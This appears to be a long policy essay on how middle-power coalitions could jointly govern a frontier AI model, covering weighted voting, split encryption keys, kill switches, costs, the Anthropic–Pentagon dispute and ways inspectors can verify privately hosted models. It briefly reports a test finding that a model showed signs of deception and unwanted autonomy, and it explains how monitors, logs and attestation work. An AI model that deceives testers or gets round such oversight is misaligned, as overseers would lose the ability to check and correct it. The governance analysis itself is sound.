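A month earlier, Britain and Canada had renewed a similar arrangement, agreeing to share information about the risks of frontier models and to look into staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The same month, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain now has bilateral agreements that could grow into a group of countries, but it has more to lose in its relationship with the United States than most possible partners do.

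The United States has meanwhile assembled a larger group, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain for AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* treats this as evidence that middle powers fall back on American frameworks when they have not built their own. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France had opposed it and within weeks of the order that cut EU members off from Anthropic's models.

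Researchers and companies have gone further than ministers in sharing computers. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) reports that AI laboratories and cloud providers from several countries pooled computing power for Apertus, an open-source Swiss model. France's supercomputing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol are working on ways for centres in different countries to train a model together while each keeps its own data. These projects give participants practice in sharing computing power, but the participants do not have to settle who may switch off a model whose weights are secret.

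### How CERN, Intelsat, EuroHPC and Urenco decide

Advocates most often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent. Its members pay roughly according to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Slovakia. Large countries accept this partly because CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so being outvoted does not deprive them of anything secret. Belfield considers the comparison weak for that reason. A frontier model has military uses, and a state that pays a fifth of the cost will probably want more than one vote in twenty-odd.

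Intelsat tied each country's votes to its use of the system. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964, only two years after Congress committed the United States to the project. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders estimated each country's use from its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed a further 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

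The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and because the Americans promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. That bargain might be harder to repeat in a shared AI project. The allies' position improved after 1964 as their technology caught up, whereas an American lead in AI could grow once AI speeds up AI research. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then have less reason to promise to take a smaller share later.

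EuroHPC, the partnership that funds European supercomputers, gives the EU half the votes on its board and its participating states the other half. When the board votes on buying machines, the states' votes are weighted by their financial contributions, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. Time on each machine is divided according to who paid for it, so states can use their own share without the others approving each job. A pooled host could divide everyday use the same way and keep joint votes for new models, new members and changes in security.

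Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, is the closest precedent for keeping a shared model's weights secret. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies own the rest. Under a 1970 treaty, the British, Dutch and German governments must all agree on sensitive matters such as transfers of technology. Urenco nevertheless operates a plant in New Mexico, where the centrifuges are a "black box". The United States gets enriched uranium and has jurisdiction over the site, but does not learn how to make the centrifuges. France has a plant with the same centrifuges on similar terms.

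A group of states could treat weights the same way. The country with the data centre would guard it and use the model, but encryption would stop its officials from seeing the weights. Urenco's centrifuge designs did leak, however. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan still needed years to build the centrifuges, whereas someone who stole usable weights would need only enough chips to run them.

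### Weighted votes and vetoes

An example shows how much the details of a voting rule matter. Suppose five states, A to E, pay 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the cost of a shared model and hold votes in proportion. A decision needs at least 65% of the votes.

| Members in favour | Votes | Passes at 65% | Passes if three members must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65% | Yes | No |
| A, C and D | 67% | Yes | Yes |
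| A, C and E | 63% | No | No |
| B, C, D and E | 60% | No | No |

A has a veto, because the other four have only 60% between them. A and B can also decide everything on their own. Requiring the support of at least three members stops A and B from deciding alone but leaves A's veto in place.

Under both rules together, nine combinations of members can pass a decision, and all nine include A. B is decisive in five of them, meaning that the decision would fail if B changed sides. C and D are each decisive in three, although C pays more than D, and E is decisive in one. E might reasonably ask why it should pay 8% of the cost for so little influence, but guaranteed use of the model may be worth more to it than the vote.

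Changing the threshold changes which members have a veto. At 60%, the other four members could outvote A, but only if they all agreed. At 76%, B would have a veto as well, since everyone else adds up to 75%. A sensible treaty would set different thresholds for different decisions. For example, pausing a model that seems dangerous should take fewer votes than restarting it, and releasing the weights should take the most, because members cannot undo a release.

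In Forethought's design, a safeguard against control by one country could easily weaken. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and 23% would be for sale. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies, which cannot vote, bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52/77 of them, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. The only remaining check would be the founders' separate agreement, which the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out.

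### Split keys

A vote among the owners has little force if the state hosting the servers can ignore it. The owners can help enforce their votes by encrypting the model's weights and splitting the key among themselves, so that a server can load the model only when enough owners cooperate.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. To let any three of five members recover a secret number *s*, the owners choose random numbers *a* and *b* and draw the curve

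f(x) = s + ax + bx².

Each member receives one point on the curve. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three members can work out *s*, its value at x = 0. Two members learn nothing about *s*, because for every possible value of *s* there is a curve of this kind that passes through both their points. In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, which makes the secrecy exact. If the rule requires *k* members, the owners use a curve of degree *k* − 1.

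If *k* of *n* key-holding members must agree to run the model, it can still run when *n* − *k* of them refuse, but any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. The last column below is calculated for five members, each assumed to be able and willing to supply its part of the key 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Members needed to run the model | Refusals that stop it | Chance that enough members are available |
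|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 77.4% |

With 5-of-5, every member has a veto, but one cyberattack, change of government or lost key can deprive all five of the model. Interruptions are much less likely with 3-of-5, but a member needs two allies to block a use it objects to. The table assumes that members refuse independently. If the United States put pressure on all five in the same week, several might refuse at once, so interruptions would be more likely than the table suggests.

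States can also divide the key according to how much money each contributes. The five states in the voting example could create 100 key parts, give A 40 of them, B 25 and so on, and require 65 to decrypt the weights. To add the three-member rule, they would encrypt the weights a second time under an ordinary 3-of-5 key. Forethought proposes giving each of nine founders one key part and requiring two-thirds of the parts, or six, so any four founders could withhold the weights. It would also give the leaders of all nine access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, one founder could stop the machines, while withholding the weights would still take four.

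A split key controls whether a server can load the model. Once the model is loaded, the server can keep running it until someone restarts the server. To be able to stop a running model, members need the server to require their approval again at regular intervals. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop without a fresh signed certificate, and others that begin a training run only after every party has approved it. Frequent renewal lets members stop the model quickly but increases the risk that a network failure will interrupt it. The key also has to be assembled inside protected hardware, such as that used for confidential computing, because an official who saw the whole key could copy it.

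All these arrangements fail once one member has a complete copy of the weights that it can use without the others. That member can ignore later votes, run the model for purposes the others have forbidden, or keep it after leaving. Plans for a shared model have this problem if they promise each country its own copy. Under Belfield's plan, licensed bodies would receive weights that they could adapt. Inspectors would check that these bodies did not pass the weights on or give the model dangerous abilities, but if they discovered a breach, they could not retrieve the copy.

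The owners could limit the damage by keeping the newest version of the model under split keys and giving every member an unrestricted copy of the previous one. A member that lost a vote, or lost contact with the others, would still have a model good enough for public services, and the group would keep joint control of the abilities it worried about most.

### Splitting the model itself

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, a 2018 paper by Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested splitting the network instead of the key. Each party holds some of the model's layers, and an input passes through each party's layers in turn, so nobody can use the model unless every party cooperates. Existing cryptographic methods for computing jointly on secret numbers gave stronger guarantees but were far too slow for training large networks.

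The obvious attack is for one party to train a replacement for the part of the model it lacks. The DeepMind team tested this on image recognition and video games by removing parts of trained models and measuring how much training it took to restore their performance. The difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on which ones, and it was greater for game-playing agents than for image classifiers. The team concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive, a condition that frontier models meet much better than the models of 2018 did. However, a party that can send the complete model many questions can instead train a rival on the answers.

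Later work has mostly split models to pool hardware rather than to share authority. In 2022 a research project called Petals spread the layers of a model with 176 billion weights across volunteers' computers and produced about one word or part of a word per second. States with fast private links and AI chips could run a model much faster, but every answer would still cross borders several times. If one country's data centre failed, the model would stop, just as it would under a 5-of-5 key. For most groups of states, split keys in protected hardware are the simpler choice.

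### Whether a coalition could afford the frontier

The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster for it would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. A group of rich countries could afford these sums. The projections start from single models made by Elon Musk's company xAI and assume that costs keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times for clusters. The *Blueprint* warns readers to treat the projections with caution.

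Leicht's estimate is $500 billion because it covers a whole laboratory for four years instead of one model. About $275–300 billion would buy some 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them, which would use 5–6 gigawatts of power. Staff would cost $65 billion, since the project would have to match American pay without offering shares that might rise sharply in value. He sets aside another $80 billion for energy subsidies and other payments to keep the support of voters and host regions. The rest would go on energy, foreign AI agents, buying existing companies and renting computers in the meantime. Leicht says he is no expert on data centres and claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude.

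His larger figure is more realistic for a project intended to stay at the frontier. Laboratories use most of their computing power on experiments, failed attempts and AI agents that help with the research, none of which is included in the price of the final training run. When Leicht wrote, Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice the *Blueprint*'s estimate for building a leading cluster in 2026. At $500 billion, even E in the voting example would owe $40 billion.

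Advocates reply that the coalition already has much of what it needs. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each. Those five would supply about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan if all their chips worked only on the shared model. The *Blueprint* also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left for American laboratories long ago, so they are potential recruits rather than researchers the coalition already has.

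The advocates also argue that clever methods can replace some of the spending, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral have shown. Leicht counters that although a new method might come from anywhere, a laboratory with far more chips is the most likely to find it and the quickest to exploit it.

Distributed training would let the coalition train one model on its scattered machines. Ordinarily, thousands of chips exchange results after every small step of training, which requires very fast connections within one site. In methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes, so an ordinary long-distance link is fast enough. The American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents.

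In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that distributed training would let countries pool both chips and electricity, citing a RAND report that one of them co-wrote. They concede that nobody has yet shown the newest methods working at the scale of the largest models. They also accept that Europe has about a tenth of the computing power of the United States, and that distributed training can combine Europe's chips but not add to them. Belfield mentions an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

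Abecassis and colleagues argue that a project that falls short of the frontier could still be useful, because it would train engineers, build data centres and strengthen members' bargaining position. Leicht considers that outcome a waste and, like Merchant, sees little strategic use for a model that lags behind. The need for a fallback is also a weak reason to train a model, since hosting open-weight models is far cheaper.

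A better reason, from Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, is that access to a foreign model gives a country no say in how the developer trains and tests it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos 5 showing signs of deception and unwanted autonomy during cyber tests. States that build their own model could try to correct such behaviour during training. Hatz also co-wrote the *Blueprint*, so this argument comes from the same group and is not independent support. Making the coalition's model safer would not necessarily make American or Chinese models safer, and a new competitor could speed up the race.

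### Free riding, exit and expulsion

If the coalition released its weights openly, outsiders would get the model for free, so each country would have a reason to let others pay. Licensing the model only to members would solve this, but it would give up the wide public benefit that might justify spending taxpayers' money. Leicht's second tier, in which outsiders pay for access without full voting rights, is a reasonable compromise.

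Members can also free-ride by demanding contracts for their own companies regardless of quality. Intelsat awarded contracts in proportion to investment only when the price and quality were competitive. The F-35 programme shared work among its partners and became notorious for delays and overspending, as Belfield points out. An AI project can tolerate less delay, because a chip that arrives two years late may no longer be worth installing.

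Exit rules have to protect the project without trapping its members. A state can leave CERN by giving notice, and its membership ends at the close of the following financial year. This gives the laboratory time to adjust its budget, but CERN has few secrets for departing physicists to take with them. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and data-centre access in advance and lose their stake if they leave early. This would make it harder for the United States to tempt them away one at a time. It would also leave a newly elected government paying for a project its voters had rejected, so the commitment should have an end date.

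The technical side of leaving is more awkward, because a departing member still has its part of the old key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two departing members and one official elsewhere could unlock any old encrypted copy they got hold of. The remaining states would need to encrypt the weights again with a new key, issue new parts and delete the old copies. They would also have to move any servers on the departing state's territory, or at least switch them off. The political side may resemble Britain's departure from the EU. Britain had helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, but lost access to the system's encrypted government signal when it left.

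A member that stops being democratic poses a harder problem, because it may want to stay. CERN's members can expel a state by a two-thirds vote, but only for failing to meet its obligations to CERN, and a government can suppress its courts while still paying its contributions. The EU can suspend a member's votes over serious breaches of democratic values. It opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018 but suspended neither country's votes, because all the other members must agree that a breach exists and the two governments promised to protect each other. The Council of Europe acted much faster, expelling Russia within three weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

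Forethought's draft treaty puts enforcement to a two-thirds vote but has no clause on leaving or expulsion. In the voting example, A could veto its own expulsion. To prevent this, the treaty would have to exclude the accused state from the vote and apply the 65% threshold to the other members, who would then need 39 of their 60 points. It should also define a breach in advance, such as cancelling an election or ignoring a constitutional court, and let an outside court decide whether one has happened. Otherwise members could use the charge against a partner they merely disagreed with. A suspended state should lose its key and its access together, which is possible only if it never received a full copy of the model.

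### Whether the United States would allow it

A coalition that excludes the United States would still train on American-designed chips, and the *Blueprint* assumes that sales of these chips will continue when it describes Europe's planned computing capacity. Leicht expects the US government to object once the project looks likely to succeed. The US government could refuse export licences for chips, or offer one member data centres and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving the coalition. Belfield adds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, which makes them unlikely to defy it.

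Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in response. If Washington cut off the coalition's chips, members would restrict the supplies that American companies need to make more, above all the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. He hopes that Nvidia, which would lose both a customer and its own supplies, would then lobby against the ban. He calls this a very risky bet. It would use up bargaining power that members could otherwise use to get assured access to American models, and it would work only if the Netherlands were willing to damage its largest company to protect a shared laboratory.

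The *Blueprint*'s supporters reply that a shared project need not be hostile. They point to the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which American and foreign supercomputing centres develop large models for science. This example may reassure Washington about a model for chemistry or climate research, but it is less likely to do so for a general model that can break into computer networks, which is the kind the coalition would most want.

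Including the United States removes this threat, but Washington would then have to accept limits on a technology in which it already leads. Forethought thinks shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips could persuade it, and that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if persuasion failed. Belfield makes much the same case and expects the United States to insist on the final say. The allies' strongest offer is access to lithography machines and chip factories. Their offer to share costs is probably the weakest, because American companies have so far raised enormous sums without help from allied governments.

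*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that private companies, rather than a government project, develop AGI, and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. This would be much easier to arrange than a treaty and would spread the profits. But it would do little for a ministry that needs the model itself, since a foreign shareholder cannot overrule an export order or demand a copy of the weights.

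A smaller project would attract less opposition and cost less if it failed. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recommend starting with a few countries, and Belfield would also begin with a pilot. Three or four states could buy a cluster together, host a good open-weight model on it and divide the computing time as EuroHPC does. They could then train a specialised version, protect its weights with split keys and practise handling a refusal, a lost key and a member's departure. If they could not agree on who may use a cluster worth a few hundred million dollars, they would know not to attempt one worth a thousand times more.

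## What outsiders can check when a model runs in private

States that share a cluster can enforce their rules only if they can find out what each of them does with it. Citizens have the same difficulty finding out what a government does with a model it hosts alone. The encryption, locked doors and network isolation that stop a supplier or a foreign state from reading a ministry's prompts also keep out people who might notice that the ministry is misusing the model or that the model is giving bad answers.

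### What a supplier stops seeing

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask, how often they ask it and what goes wrong. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. A criminal had used Anthropic's coding tool to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic would not have seen the requests if the model had been running on a disconnected system.

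The table shows what a supplier can usually see and do under each form of hosting. Contracts and confidential computing can further limit what the supplier can see.

| | Supplier-run cloud | Cloud run by a local partner | Closed weights on a disconnected system | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Readable during processing | Readable by the partner only | Nothing | Nothing |
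| Usage patterns | Accounts, volume and timing | Whatever the partner passes on, for example for billing | Whatever the government agrees to report | Nothing; the developer may not know the government uses the model |
| Failures and misuse | The supplier can spot them and compare customers | The partner may report them | The government may report them | The government has little reason to report them |
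| Power to intervene | Block a request or suspend an account | Withhold updates | Withhold the next version | None |

A court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes stop it. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it has no technical means to enforce its contractual usage policy.

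Private hosting also makes unintentional faults harder to find. A developer with thousands of customers may notice the same fault in several places and fix it for everyone, whereas an isolated ministry sees only its own cases and may attribute each one to chance.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

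In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

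On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. In early March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, and his department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

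Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

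Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and was arguing that it might poison a future version. Lin replied that many other suppliers could do the same. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

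A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the other designation, which rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority read the act to cover "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version during training and the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". It also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

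Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the act's other verbs, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling forbids the wider government ban and the boycott by contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing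 in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Elected officials and company terms

The democratic argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the brief that the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed in support of the government. The institute argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said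 the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. No government should have to ask a company for permission in the middle of a battle. The objection is even stronger for a country like Canada or Japan, because the company would be foreign.

The argument for Anthropic's limits is that "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon decide in secret what is lawful. If the law does not yet cover what AI makes possible, a supplier's refusal may be the only restraint on the government, and the only way the public learns that one was needed. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If suppliers learn from this case to stay silent, the public will lose that source of warning.

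Anthropic's limits were a weak control because the company could not see what the department asked Claude to do. It would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. The Venezuelan episode shows how haphazard this was, since it began with an executive's question to a contractor. The government has a better claim than its supplier to decide how its forces use a model, but someone still has to check that use. If the supplier should not do it, legislators, courts or inspectors have to.

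Inspectors could also address a worry the judges raised at the hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable. Independent tests of each new version would give the Pentagon better grounds for trusting a supplier than the supplier's attitude in negotiations does.

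### What an overseer can verify without reading secrets

An overseer can learn a good deal about a private host without seeing any prompts. The methods below cover different gaps, so an inspectorate would need to use several together.

| Method | What it proves | What it misses | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A server is running an approved version at the time of the check | Other servers, and what people do with the answers | Current chips support it, but rival states have not relied on it |
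| Amount of computation | Roughly how much work a declared site could have done | Undeclared sites, and the purpose of the work | Counting chips and metering power are routine; full accounts for AI are not |
| Type of computation | Whether a large training run is likely to have taken place | Small or disguised runs | Research stage |
| Tests before deployment | How one version behaved in those tests | Behaviour the tests did not bring out, and later changes | In regular use, without agreed standards |
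| Tamper-evident logs | Nobody has changed an entry since the host deposited its fingerprint | Requests that never entered the log | Mature for website security certificates, new for AI |
| Incident reports | The host noticed a problem and admitted it | Whatever the host overlooks or hides | Mature in aviation, patchy in AI |

Attestation, a signed report from a chip, can establish which model is running. The report and the approved fingerprint it is checked against should cover the model's instructions, filters and connections to other software as well as its weights, because the same model behaves differently when these settings change. For example, a model approved for translating documents could be used for surveillance once the host connects it to a database of phone records. Changing any of these settings should therefore require fresh approval.

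An overseer can check whether the amount of computing fits its stated purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, which should arouse suspicion. Finding a secret data centre is harder. The same study suggests examining the records of companies that sell data-centre equipment, since such a site needs many specialised components besides chips. It acknowledges that hidden training is harder to find when it is spread across many small sites.

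Future chips might let inspectors check claims about a model without seeing the underlying figures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes security hardware that would certify that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or that a model passed a required test, while keeping the exact size and score secret. If the hardware covered nearly all the computing work at a site, the site's owner could also show that no large forbidden job had run there. This secrecy would suit a defence ministry, but no state yet uses such a system to enforce an agreement, and a country would have to trust hardware that a rival may have designed.

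Checking every use of a particular model is the hardest task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the most promising way is to keep the weights at a small number of monitored locations, with security strong enough to withstand the developer's own staff. Private hosting makes this harder, because each government that receives a copy adds another location to monitor. This drawback of national control affects other countries as well as the host. Governments can reduce it by sharing sites, or by following the same study's advice to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

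Logs can be made hard to falsify with the hash function H that attestation uses. The fingerprint of each new entry, *e*ᵢ, also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

The host keeps the log entries and sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day. If an official later edits an old entry, all the fingerprints that follow it change and no longer match the ones the outside body holds. The outside body learns nothing about the prompts from a fingerprint. An official can still avoid the log by sending requests to an unrecorded server, so an overseer has to check the log against the amount of computation used.

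An independent auditor could also use the risk scores in Claude Gov, receiving a daily count of high-scoring prompts and asking a colleague with security clearance to read a sample. The scores would need testing first, since a monitor that flags every mention of a weapon would be useless in a defence ministry.

Incident reports depend on the host's honesty, but they can reveal faults that no meter would detect. In aviation, many countries encourage reporting by protecting pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. AI has nothing as well established. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive system for publicly reporting the misuse of models, even those that anyone can use.

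### Testing a closed model without leaking it

Outside testers need access to a model, and their access can itself become a security risk. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. To help developers decide how much to share, Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels:

- **Black-box access.** Testers send prompts and see the answers, with only basic documentation. They can find obvious failures but may misjudge the causes.
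- **Grey-box access.** Testers also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and may be able to train it further. This helps them find abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out.
- **White-box access.** Testers can examine the weights, the training data and the developer's own safety findings. This probably gives the most accurate assessment, but a leak would do the most damage.

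The report then matches each type of access with seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that stays open after the work ends. Even black-box access carries some risk, because a tester could use the answers to distil the model. Developers should therefore give testers only the access a particular test requires, for a limited time. This guidance is more useful than the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "sufficient access" without defining it.

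The framework draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI laboratories, and Google supported the work. It covers independent testers of closed models and leaves out government regulators and open-weight models. It also assumes the developer owns the secrets, but a private host has two sets of secrets, the developer's weights and the government's data. A tester working inside the building may see both.

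An overseer can avoid most of this problem by testing the model before the government installs it. Testers would examine the model at a secure site with no government data and certify its fingerprint, so later inspectors would only have to confirm that the host was running the certified version. This is feasible, since Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If the government trains the model further on its own files, however, the new version needs its own test, which cleared testers would have to run inside the government's facility.

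According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it, without supervision from Anthropic. These tests protect the Pentagon from a bad model, but they don't protect the public if the Pentagon misuses it, because the Pentagon sets the tests itself.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

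States have let foreigners inspect some of their most sensitive factories for decades. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its material and keeps accounts, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample. For any period, the material unaccounted for is

(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

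Small differences are normal because measurements are imprecise. Inspectors look for larger ones. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes cameras in AI data centres for the same purpose, along with visits during construction to check for hidden rooms.

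The IAEA's rules protect industrial secrets. A state can ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending copies to the agency in Vienna. At centrifuge plants such as Urenco's, inspectors may enter the halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. They can look for signs of enrichment beyond the declared level without learning how the machines work.

A state can also reject individual inspectors. The fear of spying behind this right is reasonable, since journalists revealed in 1999 that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. But states can abuse the right. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country. The agency's board can discuss repeated refusals, but it cannot force a government to admit anyone.

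The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals more directly with military secrets. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. It can, however, limit what inspectors see through "managed access". Officials may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present. They may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

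The convention also limits objections to inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject an inspector newly added to the list, and once it receives notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. This is a better model for AI than the IAEA's rule because a host with something to hide cannot hold back its objections until it learns who is coming.

Challenge inspections have been weaker in practice than on paper. No state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and might provoke a retaliatory request. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the convention does not contain. An AI agreement should therefore rely mainly on routine visits, which involve no accusation.

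Delay also matters more when inspecting AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Traces of a nerve agent may survive that long, but an engineer can delete a model in minutes. Surprise inspections are therefore less useful for AI than records the host deposited outside the building before anyone had a reason to change them.

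### An inspection of a government data centre

Suppose a group of states lets each member host a certified model for defence planning, but forbids members to train new models on the same machines or use the hosted model to select targets. One member has declared a site with 250 servers of eight chips each. It has given the inspectorate floor plans, the chips' serial numbers and daily fingerprints of its logs. Four inspectors arrive on 24 hours' notice. The host's officials have covered the wall maps and turned off the screens, and they escort the inspectors everywhere.

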